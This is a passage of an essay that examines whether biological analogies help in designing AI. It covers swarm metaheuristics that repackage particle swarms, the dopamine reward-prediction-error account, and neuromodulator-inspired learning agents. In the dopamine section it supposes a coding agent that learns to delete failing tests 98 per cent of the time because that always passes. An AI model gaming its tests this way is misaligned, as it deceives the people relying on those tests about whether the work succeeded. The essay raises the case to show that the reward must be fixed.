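Here p is the best position the particle itself has found and l is the best position its neighbours have found. The numbers a and b are random draws between 0 and 1, and ω, φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed settings. The main rule for moving a bat is

v ← v + d(g − x)

x ← x + v

where g is the best position any bat has found and d, the bat's "frequency", is a random number between two limits.

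The lines for updating x are already the same. To turn the particle's velocity rule into the bat's, set ω to 1, so that the old velocity carries over unchanged, and set φ₁ to 0, which removes the pull towards the particle's own best position. Then make all particles neighbours of one another, so that l becomes g. This leaves

v ← v + φ₂b(g − x)

Since b lies between 0 and 1, φ₂b is a random number between 0 and φ₂. If the bat's lower frequency limit is 0 and its upper limit is φ₂, the two rules are identical. For example, if x = 3, v = 1, g = 7 and the random factor is 0.5, both rules give a new velocity of 3 and a new position of 6.

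Each simulated bat also has a "loudness" that falls over time. The algorithm sometimes tries a random point near g, and moves the bat there only if the point is better than g and a random draw is below the loudness. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace this rule to simulated annealing, with loudness as the temperature, but the match is looser than they suggest. Simulated annealing always accepts improvements and uses temperature to decide whether to accept worse solutions. The bat algorithm never accepts a worse point and rejects more improvements as loudness falls, a difference that gives little reason to prefer it.

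The biology does not explain the design either. Xin-She Yang, who designed the bat algorithm, assumed that bats tell prey from obstacles "in some magical way" and that their loudness can only decrease. In the algorithm, every bat also flies towards the best-placed bat.

Earlier, Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) had also concluded that the bat, firefly and grey wolf algorithms reuse ideas from particle swarms. The antlion algorithm turned out to be an evolution strategy. It simulates an ant's long random walk to disturb each solution, but Camacho-Villalón and colleagues show that a single draw from a normal distribution has the same kind of effect with much less computation.

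Such criticism has had little effect. The grey wolf paper had 8,468 citations by June 2022. More than 90 people signed an open letter to journal editors, *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (2021), but the number of new algorithms kept growing. *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) puts the total at over 500.

### The defenders' replies

Geem, who created harmony search, answered Weyland's 2010 paper in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* He argued that each method has unique features, that algorithms survive because of their performance rather than their novelty, and that Weyland was biased. He also pointed out that harmony search was originally for problems with discrete choices and evolution strategies for continuous ones. But methods first developed for different problems can still follow the same procedure, and Weyland's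 later proof concerns the procedure. Sörensen quotes Geem as admitting that he had searched Wikipedia for the relevant evolution strategy and could not find it.

Yang (2020) made a better argument in *Nature-Inspired Optimization Algorithms*, some months before Camacho-Villalón and colleagues published their first analysis of his bat and firefly algorithms. He wrote that algorithms with similar equations can search in very different ways. For example, two algorithms might both add a random step to the current position, but one draws its steps from a normal distribution and the other from a Lévy distribution, which produces mostly short steps and an occasional huge one. By Yang's formulas, the typical distance covered after 10,000 steps is 100 times that of one step in the normal case and 1,000 times in a typical Lévy case.

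Removing the names carelessly may make two different methods look the same, so a plain description has to include the probability distributions, time delays and order of operations. But an engineer can specify a Lévy distribution without mentioning the cuckoos that Yang associated with it. In the bat algorithm, his "frequency tuning" is the random number d.

Saka, Hasancebi and Geem (2016) argue in *Metaheuristics in structural optimization and discussions on harmony search algorithm* that the metaphor does not matter as long as the tools are efficient and robust. Hassabis and colleagues similarly hold that only what works matters. This view is reasonable when the aim is performance, but it means accepting that the metaphor provides no evidence. Yang himself writes that it is unclear why these algorithms work and exactly when they do, and that most applications have been small.

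Failing this test is no reason to throw a design away. The stress variable, for example, becomes a counter that leaks:

s ← 0.98s + f

where f is 1 if a test has just failed and 0 otherwise, and the program blocks deletion while s is above a threshold. Programmers already use a similar device, the circuit breaker, which stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. For safety work this is good news, because engineers can look up how circuit breakers go wrong. They would be less likely to do so if they knew the variable only as cortisol.

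### Matched baselines, ablation and dose

Research on water network design shows how misleading a weak comparison can be. Researchers had tried genetic algorithms, simulated annealing, frog-leaping algorithms, an immune algorithm, and a combination of particle swarms and harmony search. Nearly all reported excellent results, but on only three or four small test problems. When De Corte and Sörensen reviewed the methods, they found that none could beat a simple rule that takes one paragraph to explain, although the most complicated method took almost seven pages.

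For the coding agent, the baseline has to block deletion as often as the stress variable does. Suppose the agent makes 100 destructive deletions in a long trial without the variable and 50 with it, and that the variable blocks deletion 30 per cent of the time. Random blocking for the same share of the time would leave about 70, so the agent's reduced opportunity to delete is enough to explain 30 of the 50 prevented deletions. If an ordinary counter that blocks deletion after three failures in fifty steps also leaves 50, the stress variable's gradual decay has added nothing.

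The baseline also needs as much tuning as the hormone version. Sörensen describes researchers who adjust their algorithm separately for each test problem, and some who choose the random seed that gives the best result. If the engineers try 200 settings for artificial cortisol and one for the counter, cortisol will probably perform better just because it was tuned more.

A baseline comparison tests a whole system, so ablation is needed to show which part is responsible for its performance. The grey wolf algorithm moves all its solutions towards the three best ones, which represent the leaders of the pack. Its inventors reported that the first version tended to get stuck. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that this version lacked a second source of random disturbance, which starts large and shrinks to nothing. The inventors described this addition as wolves spreading out to search for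 prey, although they had not listed searching among the phases of the hunt. The rule based on the wolves' hierarchy apparently performed badly until the inventors added this disturbance.

The moth-flame algorithm had a similar problem. It is based on the spiral flight of moths around artificial lights, which traps the moths, and a direct copy quickly trapped the search too. The inventor fixed this by reassigning the simulated moths to different flames and gradually removing the worst flames, neither of which real moths can do.

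Varying the strength of the stress variable can reveal more than removing it. Engineers can run the agent with the variable at zero, half, normal and double strength, and record both the agent's mistakes and the useful work it fails to finish. They can also hold the variable constant at its average value. A stricter test replays values recorded in another run, which preserves every rise and fall but breaks the connection with the agent's own failures. If the replayed signal prevents just as many mistakes, its timing relative to those failures does not matter, and the reason for building the variable was wrong.

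### A prediction that could fail

A useful analogy can help engineers predict how a method will fail. Metal that cools too fast keeps its defects because its atoms get stuck before they reach their best positions. This suggests that simulated annealing will get stuck in a poor solution if its temperature drops too quickly, which is why users choose the cooling schedule carefully. Echolocation, by contrast, doesn't seem to help users predict when the bat algorithm will fail.

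Engineers could get a prediction of this kind from artificial cortisol if they added the feedback that the stress variable lacks. Suppose that when the signal stays high, the agent gradually produces less of it, and that a human operator can also raise the signal by hand during risky work. When patients take cortisol-like drugs for a long time, the drugs can suppress the body's own production, so patients who stop suddenly may have too little cortisol until production recovers. By analogy, the agent should be least cautious just after the operator stops raising the signal, and the effect should be worse after a week of use than after an hour.

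The plain description already implies the dip in caution, because the code determines how the signal behaves, but people reading it might not notice. To check, the engineers could give the description to colleagues who have not heard about cortisol and ask them to list the ways the system might fail. If the colleagues predict the dip, ordinary engineering would have supplied the idea without the biology. If they miss it and the dip appears in the trial, the biology has helped the team find a hazard that they would otherwise have released with the agent. If there is no dip, the engineers need to check the mapping to find which part of the feedback they failed to copy.

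## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Neuroscientists describe dopamine using the reward prediction error, a formula from reinforcement learning. The formula gives the difference between the reward an agent receives or now expects and the reward it expected before. Researchers have tested it on animals for about three decades, and no other analogy between a neuromodulator and AI has done as well.

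### One light and one drop of juice

The standard version is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. It is the bracketed part of the learning rule in Murphy's survey.

Suppose a light comes on at random moments and, after a short pause, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ = 1 and the learning rate be 0.5. Because the agent can't predict when the light will come on, its estimate of future reward just before the light stays at 0.

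On the first trial the agent's estimates are all 0, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice, and the estimate for the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the juice is only 0.5. There is also an error of 0.5 when the pause begins, because the agent has learned that juice follows the pause, and this raises the estimate for the light to 0.25. On the third trial the light produces an error of 0.25. The error keeps moving back towards the earliest sign of juice until the estimates for the light and the pause are both 1.

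| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares this formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. The juice was due more than a second after the light, and no other signal marked the time.

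All three rows of the table match the reward prediction error. If dopamine simply signalled pleasure, the trained monkey's neurons should have kept responding to the juice, and there would be no obvious reason for their firing to dip when the expected juice did not arrive.

The match is more impressive because nobody had designed the formula to fit these neurons. As Schultz and colleagues explain, behavioural data on how animals learn predictions had inspired the TD algorithm, which Sutton and Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. One such finding is "blocking". If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. In the formula, the light already predicts the food, so the error is zero and no learning occurs.

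Later experiments tested the size of the response as well as its direction. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the TD error should be largest in the middle of the sequence. The responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed that pattern.

### From game-playing agents to mice

Neuroscientists have also borrowed ideas from AI. An ordinary TD agent learns only the average reward to expect, so it gives the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and to a coin toss between 0 and 10. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that agents should learn the whole distribution of possible rewards, and introduced an algorithm for this that achieved state-of-the-art results on a set of video games.

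One simple way to learn a distribution is to train many predictors at once, each weighting positive and negative errors differently. For the coin toss between 0 and 10, a predictor that weights both equally settles at 5. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) equals 7.5 − 0. With the opposite weighting, it settles at 2.5. If a reward of 5 then arrives, the error is −2.5 for the optimistic predictor, +2.5 for the pessimistic one and zero for the one in the middle.

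Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, predicted that dopamine neurons should show the same spread if the brain learns this way. Under the older theory, every neuron should switch from a dip to a burst at about the same reward size. The researchers tested these predictions on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres.

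The reward size at which neurons switched from firing below their resting rate to firing above it varied widely. For some it lay between the two smallest rewards, and for others between the two largest. A reward of 5 microlitres made 13 of 40 neurons fire significantly above their resting rate and 10 fire significantly below it. The switching points in one random half of the data predicted those in the other half, so noise could not explain the spread. Licking before the reward, a sign of what the mouse expected, had no relation to how optimistic each neuron was. This is evidence against the possibility that the neurons differed because most came from different recording sessions and a mouse expected more on some days.

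In a second task, smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reward. About a third of the neurons responded optimistically to the 50 per cent smell, and about as many responded pessimistically. Neurons that weighted positive errors more heavily switched from reduced to increased firing at larger rewards, as predicted. Of the predictions, this one depended most on the details of the algorithm.

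The fifth test requires this kind of prediction, and this one contradicted the standard theory. The recordings don't establish what causes the spread. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that it comes from differences in how individual neurons scale their response to reward. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* applies a similar analysis to the front of the brain, where the measure is harder to interpret. Many neurons there fire more for every reward, even a poor one, so the analysis must compare each response with the neuron's own average. That calculation gives a neuron a switching point whether or not the neuron signals errors.

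In the DeepMind article *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) write that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" because the brain already uses the algorithm. The discovery is modest support at best, because tests on games had already shown that the method works. Dabney and colleagues report that it can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson only speculate about whether the brain benefits for the same reason.

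The pessimistic end of the distribution is the useful part for control. Bellemare and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had used reward distributions to make agents account for risk. A coding agent that tracks the worst likely outcomes could reject an action with a good average result but a small chance of wiping a database. The reason for this design is the harm a rare disaster would do, which doesn't depend on whether dopamine neurons in mice differ from one another.

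### A circuit that subtracts

Recordings can match a formula even if the brain calculates something else. Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard therefore looked for a circuit that performs the subtraction, and describes a candidate in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025). Mesa (2026) explains in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that natural rewards activate many parts of the brain at once, so the team used light to stimulate dopamine fibres directly and paired this stimulation with a smell. Neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, gradually began to respond to the smell, as they do when a smell predicts water.

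The team then stimulated those striatal neurons, and the dopamine neurons fired a burst, followed by a delayed inhibition. These two effects are enough to approximate the formula. If the striatal neurons signal the current value, then when value jumps from 0 to 1, excitation arrives first and the dopamine neurons burst. If value then stays at 1, the new excitation and the delayed inhibition roughly cancel. Their relative strength would act like the discount factor γ, which might help explain why some animals are more impatient than others. The circuit also worked in untrained mice, so it seems to exist before learning begins.

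The experiment supports the analogy at the level of the algorithm, but Mesa also quotes neuroscientists who want more evidence. The team measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, and Kauê Costa says that showing an effect on their choices would make the case stronger. The mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Uchida himself says TD error is only part of how animals learn from reward.

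### Signals that carry more than value

Several findings do not fit the simple formula. A plain TD agent learns a cue's value from what has followed that cue. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons also respond to cues that have never come before a reward, if the rat can infer from other experience that those cues predict reward. In some tasks, dopamine also climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a well-trained TD agent would have almost no error left at that point.

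These results could still fit a prediction error that draws on a better source of predictions. The idea that the error concerns only value is harder to defend. If a rat expects one flavour of milk and gets another that it likes equally, the value is the same, so the TD error is zero. Yet *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) concludes from studies of rats and humans that dopamine signals contain information beyond value. An engineer could describe such a signal as a list of errors, one for each feature of the outcome, but the TD error is a single number.

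Dopamine also differs from the TD error in how it affects behavior. In a TD agent, the error affects behavior only by changing the estimates the agent acts on. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that bursts of dopamine also drive an animal's response to a cue directly. If they are right, a TD agent reproduces dopamine's role in learning but leaves out this direct effect.

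### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a rival theory called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. A TD learner sees the light and predicts what will come next, whereas an ANCCR learner waits until something important happens, such as the arrival of juice, and looks back for its cause. If the light came on before the juice much more often than it comes on in general, the light is probably a cause. In this theory, dopamine signals a causal link between events instead of a prediction error.

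The theories often agree, because a light that reliably comes before juice is both a good predictor and a likely cause. One difference is the speed of learning. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in ANCCR, the memory of possible causes fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

Suppose one mouse gets a light followed by juice 60 times in an hour, and another gets it only 6 times. In a TD model with a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the first mouse would cover 70 per cent of the distance to a correct estimate and the second only 11 per cent. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that, across many conditions, the learning rate of real mice rose in proportion to the time between rewards. The second mouse's rate would then be 0.2, and its 6 experiences would take it 74 per cent of the way, about as far as the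 first mouse. A TD model could match this result if its learning rate adjusted to how often rewards come, but the TD formula doesn't predict that adjustment. A model that looks back from rewards does explain it.

Other evidence points towards TD learning. After an animal learns that a cue predicts reward, experimenters can weaken the link by giving extra rewards without the cue. Qian and colleagues found that these extra rewards weakened the link more when they came unannounced than when a second cue announced them. A learner that looks forward from cues to rewards can explain this difference, because the second cue accounts for the extra rewards. If the animal instead looked back from rewards to cues, it should find in both cases that many rewards came without the original cue.

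*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls this conclusion premature because animals may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as roughly the same cue. Even when the second cue announces the extra rewards, every reward would then still follow what the animal treats as much the same cue, and this would protect the original link. The reply is reasonable, but it saves the theory by adding an assumption that needs its own test. If the two cues led to clearly different rewards, for example, the animals should be less likely to confuse them and the protection should shrink.

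Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit Uchida's group found does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the present state with the previous one. The TD error still describes many dopamine responses very well, but the results on learning speed are a serious problem for its simplest form.

Engineers who already use TD learning can mostly ignore the dispute, because the method provably reaches correct estimates under certain conditions and has worked in many machines. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to copy another property of dopamine. For example, an agent that gets a small reward every second would learn very differently under the two accounts.

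### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

Researchers have found the same quantities inside language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it relied on least. The probe still worked with less than 1 per cent of its inputs, and they named the remaining ones "value neurons".

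To test whether the model itself needed these neurons, the researchers set the top 1 per cent in a single layer to zero while a model with 7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2 per cent. Averaged over four layers, tested one at a time, accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent when they zeroed the same number of neurons at random. Accuracy after zeroing the top neurons ranged from 37.0 per cent for layer 2 to 1.2 per cent for layer 5.

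Random removal is a weak comparison, because most of a network's neurons matter little on their own. Xu and colleagues therefore also removed components that other researchers had identified as unusual or important. The most damaging of these removals cut accuracy in layer 2 to 65.8 per cent, still far above 37.0. They name large activation sizes as one alternative explanation they have not ruled out. This matters because a model that cannot estimate its chances of success should still be able to multiply, so a fall to 1.2 per cent suggests that these neurons carry much more than an estimate of value.

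The "dopamine neurons" are supposed to track the temporal-difference (TD) error. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found the key step of a solution and dipped when it made a mistake. The general pattern is much weaker, with an average correlation of 0.28 between the probe's output and the estimated error across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, at the best of four settings.

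The signals can still be useful. Using the probe for dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next steps in a solution gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random and 67.3 per cent for prompting the model to estimate how likely each step was to be right. The value neurons were less impressive at predicting success before the model started to answer. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor.

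Xu and colleagues write that "value" and "dopamine" describe analogous roles in a calculation and do not establish a biological correspondence. Their "neurons" are individual numbers, picked out by probes from the thousands that pass between layers. They have not looked at models above 32 billion parameters, or at tasks where answers are hard to score, such as open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results.

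A probe can predict success, and to some extent changes in the chance of success, from a few of a model's internal numbers. The name "dopamine" also implies that the model learns from this signal. Schultz and colleagues list four features a brain would need to use a TD error, and one is a route for the error to reach the areas that make predictions and change their connections. A language model's connections, however, stay fixed while it answers a question. Its "dopamine neurons" may register an error, but nobody has shown that anything in the model learns from it.

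A model can still adapt within a single conversation by using earlier text to guide later choices. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this by having Llama 3 70B play a simple game with two choices per round, showing it its points after each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found one feature whose correlation with the TD error was 0.58. Switching it off made the model play worse, whereas switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like those of a TD learner. Reversing the feature and strengthening it tenfold made the model's later activity match the correct values less well. This feature, which they call a "TD latent", is closer to a teaching signal, and they needed the TD formula to find it but not the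 comparison with dopamine.

Researchers could justify the name "dopamine neurons" by using it to make new predictions that experiments could disprove. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals slower to learn that pressing a bar brings food. By analogy, removing a model's dopamine neurons should harm its ability to adapt to a new game more than its ability to solve problems it has already mastered. If these neurons closely resemble biological ones, different neurons should also switch from low to high activity at different levels of success, as dopamine neurons do in mice.

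### Learning from the wrong reward

The TD formula treats the reward r as given. Schultz and colleagues point out that the designer's goals determine r in an engineered system, whereas evolution determines much of it in an animal. The error measures how far the prediction was from the reward received, whatever that reward was.

Animals learn efficiently even from a reward that does them no good. Rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain will press a bar to excite their own neurons, and often prefer this to food and sex. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons, and some continued even when each press also brought an electric shock to the foot. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), mice turned a wheel left or right for a one-second burst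 of similar stimulation. One direction produced it 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the experimenters swapped the two without warning. The mice kept adjusting their choices by trial and error, as they would for a real reward.

The same thing can happen to a coding agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever all its tests pass. Suppose honest repairs succeed 60 per cent of the time, while deleting the failing tests always works. TD learning will correctly estimate the values of these two actions as 0.6 and 1. With an inverse temperature of 10, the agent will delete the tests 98 per cent of the time. Making the learning algorithm more like dopamine signalling, with optimistic and pessimistic predictors or a faithful copy of the striatal circuit, would not help, because deleting the tests does bring more reward. The engineer has to change the reward to change what the agent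 learns to do.

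## Serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine as settings of a learning agent

Even an agent with a perfect reward signal needs a learning rate, an inverse temperature and a discount factor, and values that suit one task can ruin its performance on another. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, blamed this problem for keeping most learning robots in the laboratory, because a human expert had to find the settings by trial and error. Animals adjust to new tasks without an expert. Doya's 2002 proposal gives that job to three neuromodulators:

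- Serotonin sets the discount factor, γ.
- Noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature, β.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, α.

The idea extended the prediction-error account of dopamine, in which one number reaches much of the brain. According to the OIST textbook chapter, the neurons that produce serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine also sit in a few places and send fibres very widely. That would suit them to broadcasting a shared setting, but the anatomy doesn't show which setting each chemical carries.

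### How the three proposals have fared

An agent that plans about n steps ahead needs a discount factor of roughly 1 − 1/n, so 0.9 is enough for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. If serotonin raises the discount factor, animals with more of it should be more willing to wait for a reward. Several experiments in the OIST chapter fit this prediction. Serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating these neurons with light made animals wait longer for delayed rewards.

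But waiting also requires an animal to hold back from acting, so serotonin might suppress action without changing how much the animal values future rewards. Serotonin neurons also seem to help animals switch when the better option changes. Grossman and colleagues proposed that serotonin tracks recent prediction errors and adjusts the learning rate, the role Doya assigned to acetylcholine.

Lee and colleagues left serotonin out of their agent because there is no agreed theory of what it signals. They add that experimental results conflict on whether it works with dopamine, against it or independently of it. An engineer copying serotonin might therefore know which setting to change, but not when to change it.

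The acetylcholine proposal has held up better. Acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory information, and removing it makes the brain's connections less able to change with experience. In the striatum, acetylcholine release falls as dopamine release rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine may control how much dopamine affects learning.

Noradrenaline does seem to affect how much animals explore, but it can push them in either direction.

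### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Peter Dayan and Angela Yu (2002) proposed in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* that two kinds of uncertainty determine when noradrenaline and acetylcholine should change. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a familiar situation. For example, someone who has watched a weather forecast for years knows roughly how often it is wrong. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the situation itself may have changed, as when El Niño begins and the forecast is suddenly wrong most days.

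Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. In their example task, a person sees several coloured arrows and then a light on the left or right. Arrows of one colour predict the side of the light fairly reliably, and the rest are useless. The experimenter sometimes changes the useful colour without warning. When the arrow is wrong, the person has to decide whether it was wrong by chance or the useful colour has changed.

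In their model, acetylcholine stands for the estimated chance that the useful arrow is wrong, and noradrenaline for the doubt about whether it is still the useful one. The person should assume that the rule has changed if

noradrenaline > acetylcholine / (0.5 + acetylcholine)

The noradrenaline threshold is 0.02 if the arrow is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but 0.375 if it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, because a wrong arrow is then not much of a surprise.

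In Yu and Dayan's model, halving noradrenaline made the simulated learner stick with the old colour for too long, while halving acetylcholine made it detect changes that had not happened. Reducing both could do less harm than reducing either alone, since the two errors partly cancel. Other researchers had already reported, between 1989 and 1994, that a drug that lowers noradrenaline eased the learning problems of animals with damaged acetylcholine systems. The model therefore explains their finding only after the fact.

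Later evidence is mixed. Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* carries the abstract of a 2016 drug study by Louise Marshall and colleagues, who linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes. They gave acetylcholine a slightly different role, balancing how much a person attributes events to chance and how much to a changed situation. Dahan (2022), in *Acetylcholine in amygdala does not encode outcome uncertainty*, calls direct evidence for the original acetylcholine theory scarce. That paper's negative result covers only the amygdala, so acetylcholine could still signal uncertainty elsewhere in the brain.

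### A four-part recipe

Lee and colleagues turned these theories into an agent, which they named Doya-DaYu after Doya, Dayan and Yu. Their recipe has four parts, and the agent applies it to two chemicals:

| | Noradrenaline | Acetylcholine |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do in animals? | Shifts the balance between exploring and using what they know | Changes how fast they learn |
| What does it signal? | Unexpected uncertainty | The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty |
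| What can the agent measure instead? | E, its uncertainty from ignorance | E, and A, the irreducible noise in the rewards |
| Which function links the measurement to a setting? | β = 1 / (mean of E over all actions) | α = E / (E + A) |

More experience reduces E, the uncertainty from not knowing the odds, but not A, the uncertainty that remains once the odds are known. A gambler who has learned that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss.

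To estimate E, the agent trains several learners at once and measures how much their value estimates vary. To estimate A, it keeps a running average of the squared prediction error, δ²:

A ← A + c(δ² − A)

where c is a small fixed rate. With A = 1, c = 0.1 and an error of 3, the new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 1.8.

The two formulas then give the following settings. The last column shows how often the agent picks the better of two options whose values differ by 1, if E is the same for both:

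| Situation | E | A | Learning rate | Inverse temperature | Picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Familiar | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 98% |
| New, with noisy rewards | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 56% |

In a new situation the agent learns quickly and chooses almost at random. As it gains experience, it changes its estimates less and usually takes the better option. If any one reward could easily be a fluke, an agent that knows as little as it did in the new situation explores just as much but learns slowly.

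The recipe is weakest where it maps what the chemicals signal to what the agent measures. Lee and colleagues call the match between the neuroscientists' two uncertainties and the statisticians' E and A a "rough analogy". Yu and Dayan used acetylcholine for both ignorance and noise within a familiar situation, although the two play different roles in learning. A new agent also has a high E even if nothing in its environment has changed, so a high E need not mean unexpected uncertainty.

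The agent also behaves most randomly when it knows least. In a game with small stakes, it can learn this way without doing much harm. But a coding agent that doesn't know what two commands do should ask someone or try them on a copy of the files. If it followed the formula, it would run the worse command 44 per cent of the time.

### Bursts or background level

The neurons that release noradrenaline can fire steadily at a background rate, or in short bursts when something important happens. In animals, strong bursts with a low background rate are associated with concentrating on a task, and a high background rate with distraction and trying other things.

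Doya based his proposal on bursts of noradrenaline, so more noradrenaline means a higher inverse temperature, which makes the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value more consistently. Lee and colleagues used the background level of noradrenaline, which reverses the relationship, so the agent explores more when noradrenaline is high.

Two designers can both copy noradrenaline and build agents that react to a surprise in opposite ways. Suppose an agent with an inverse temperature of 1 chooses between two options whose values differ by 1. It picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. Then a surprise doubles its noradrenaline signal. If the designer followed noradrenaline's bursts, the inverse temperature rises to 2 and the agent picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. If the designer followed the background level, the inverse temperature falls to 0.5 and the agent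 picks the better option 62 per cent of the time.

The choice has to be based on the task, and an engineer can make it without knowing anything about noradrenaline. Exploring after a surprise makes sense if the surprise is a sign that the agent's usual option is no longer the best, but less sense if it is an emergency that the agent already knows how to handle.

Lee and colleagues did make a testable prediction, although it concerns mice. They propose using light to make noradrenaline neurons fire bursts just as a mouse chooses between two water spouts, and expect its choices to become less random. They tested the opposite change in their agent. When they added a constant to its temperature (the inverse of β), it split its choices 52 to 48 between the two options, whereas the unaltered agent chose the better-looking one 75.9 per cent of the time. They could not predict whether the mice would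 learn faster or slower. In their agent, more exploration reduces uncertainty sooner, which lowers the learning rate.

### The bandit experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of several arms and each arm gives a random reward around its own average. Their version had five arms with averages between −5 and 5. After every 500 choices there was a 40 per cent chance that all the averages would change, so each set lasted 1,250 choices on average. They ran the game 210 times with different random seeds.

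The agent was compared with two alternatives. One used a fixed learning rate and a fixed inverse temperature. The other, Discounted-UCB, gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried, and gives older choices less weight when counting how often it has tried each arm.

The Doya-DaYu agent lost more reward than the other agents just after a change, while it was exploring, but performed better later and lost less overall. Its learning rate and temperature jumped at each change and then fell, as intended. The results varied a lot between runs. Versions of the agent that received the true value of A, or of both A and E, did even better. This may be partly because the agent's own estimate of A rises after any large prediction error. When the payouts change, it probably treats some of the change as noise and learns more slowly than it should.

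Lee and colleagues tuned the two rival agents but not their own, trying more than 400 combinations of settings for the first rival and more than 800 for the second. This tuning favoured the rivals, but the best discount for the second, 0.9999, was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. At 0.9999, a past choice loses half its weight only after about 6,900 further choices, by which time the payouts have usually changed several times.

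The more important problem is that neither baseline adjusts its settings during the game. The experiment is good evidence that an agent should adjust its settings when the world keeps changing, but a matched baseline would have to adjust them too, using a method not based on neuromodulators. Lee and colleagues mention one such method, change-point detection, which researchers have often used in bandit problems to detect when the payouts shift.

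### The same formula without the biology

Lee and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula for the learning rate resembles the gain in a Kalman filter, a method engineers have used since the 1960s to track spacecraft and other objects from noisy measurements.

The gain is easy to derive. Suppose a navigator has an estimate of a ship's position, and the variance of its error is E. A new measurement arrives with noise of variance A. The navigator moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the measurement. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the new estimate is

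(1 − K)²E + K²A

which is smallest when K = E / (E + A). With E = 4 and A = 1, the best K is 0.8 and the variance falls to 0.8. Going only halfway would leave it at 1.25. After the first measurement E is 0.8, so the next K is 0.44, and the one after that is 0.31. The learning rate falls with experience because each measurement leaves less to learn.

The learning rate in the Doya-DaYu agent is a standard engineering result that doesn't depend on the analogy with acetylcholine. This is not very surprising, because Yu and Dayan started from the statistics of how an ideal learner should handle uncertainty and proposed that brain chemicals carry out something close to it. Lee and colleagues then applied ideas from that tradition to a machine. The formula may well describe what acetylcholine does, but an engineer could have arrived at it without studying the brain.

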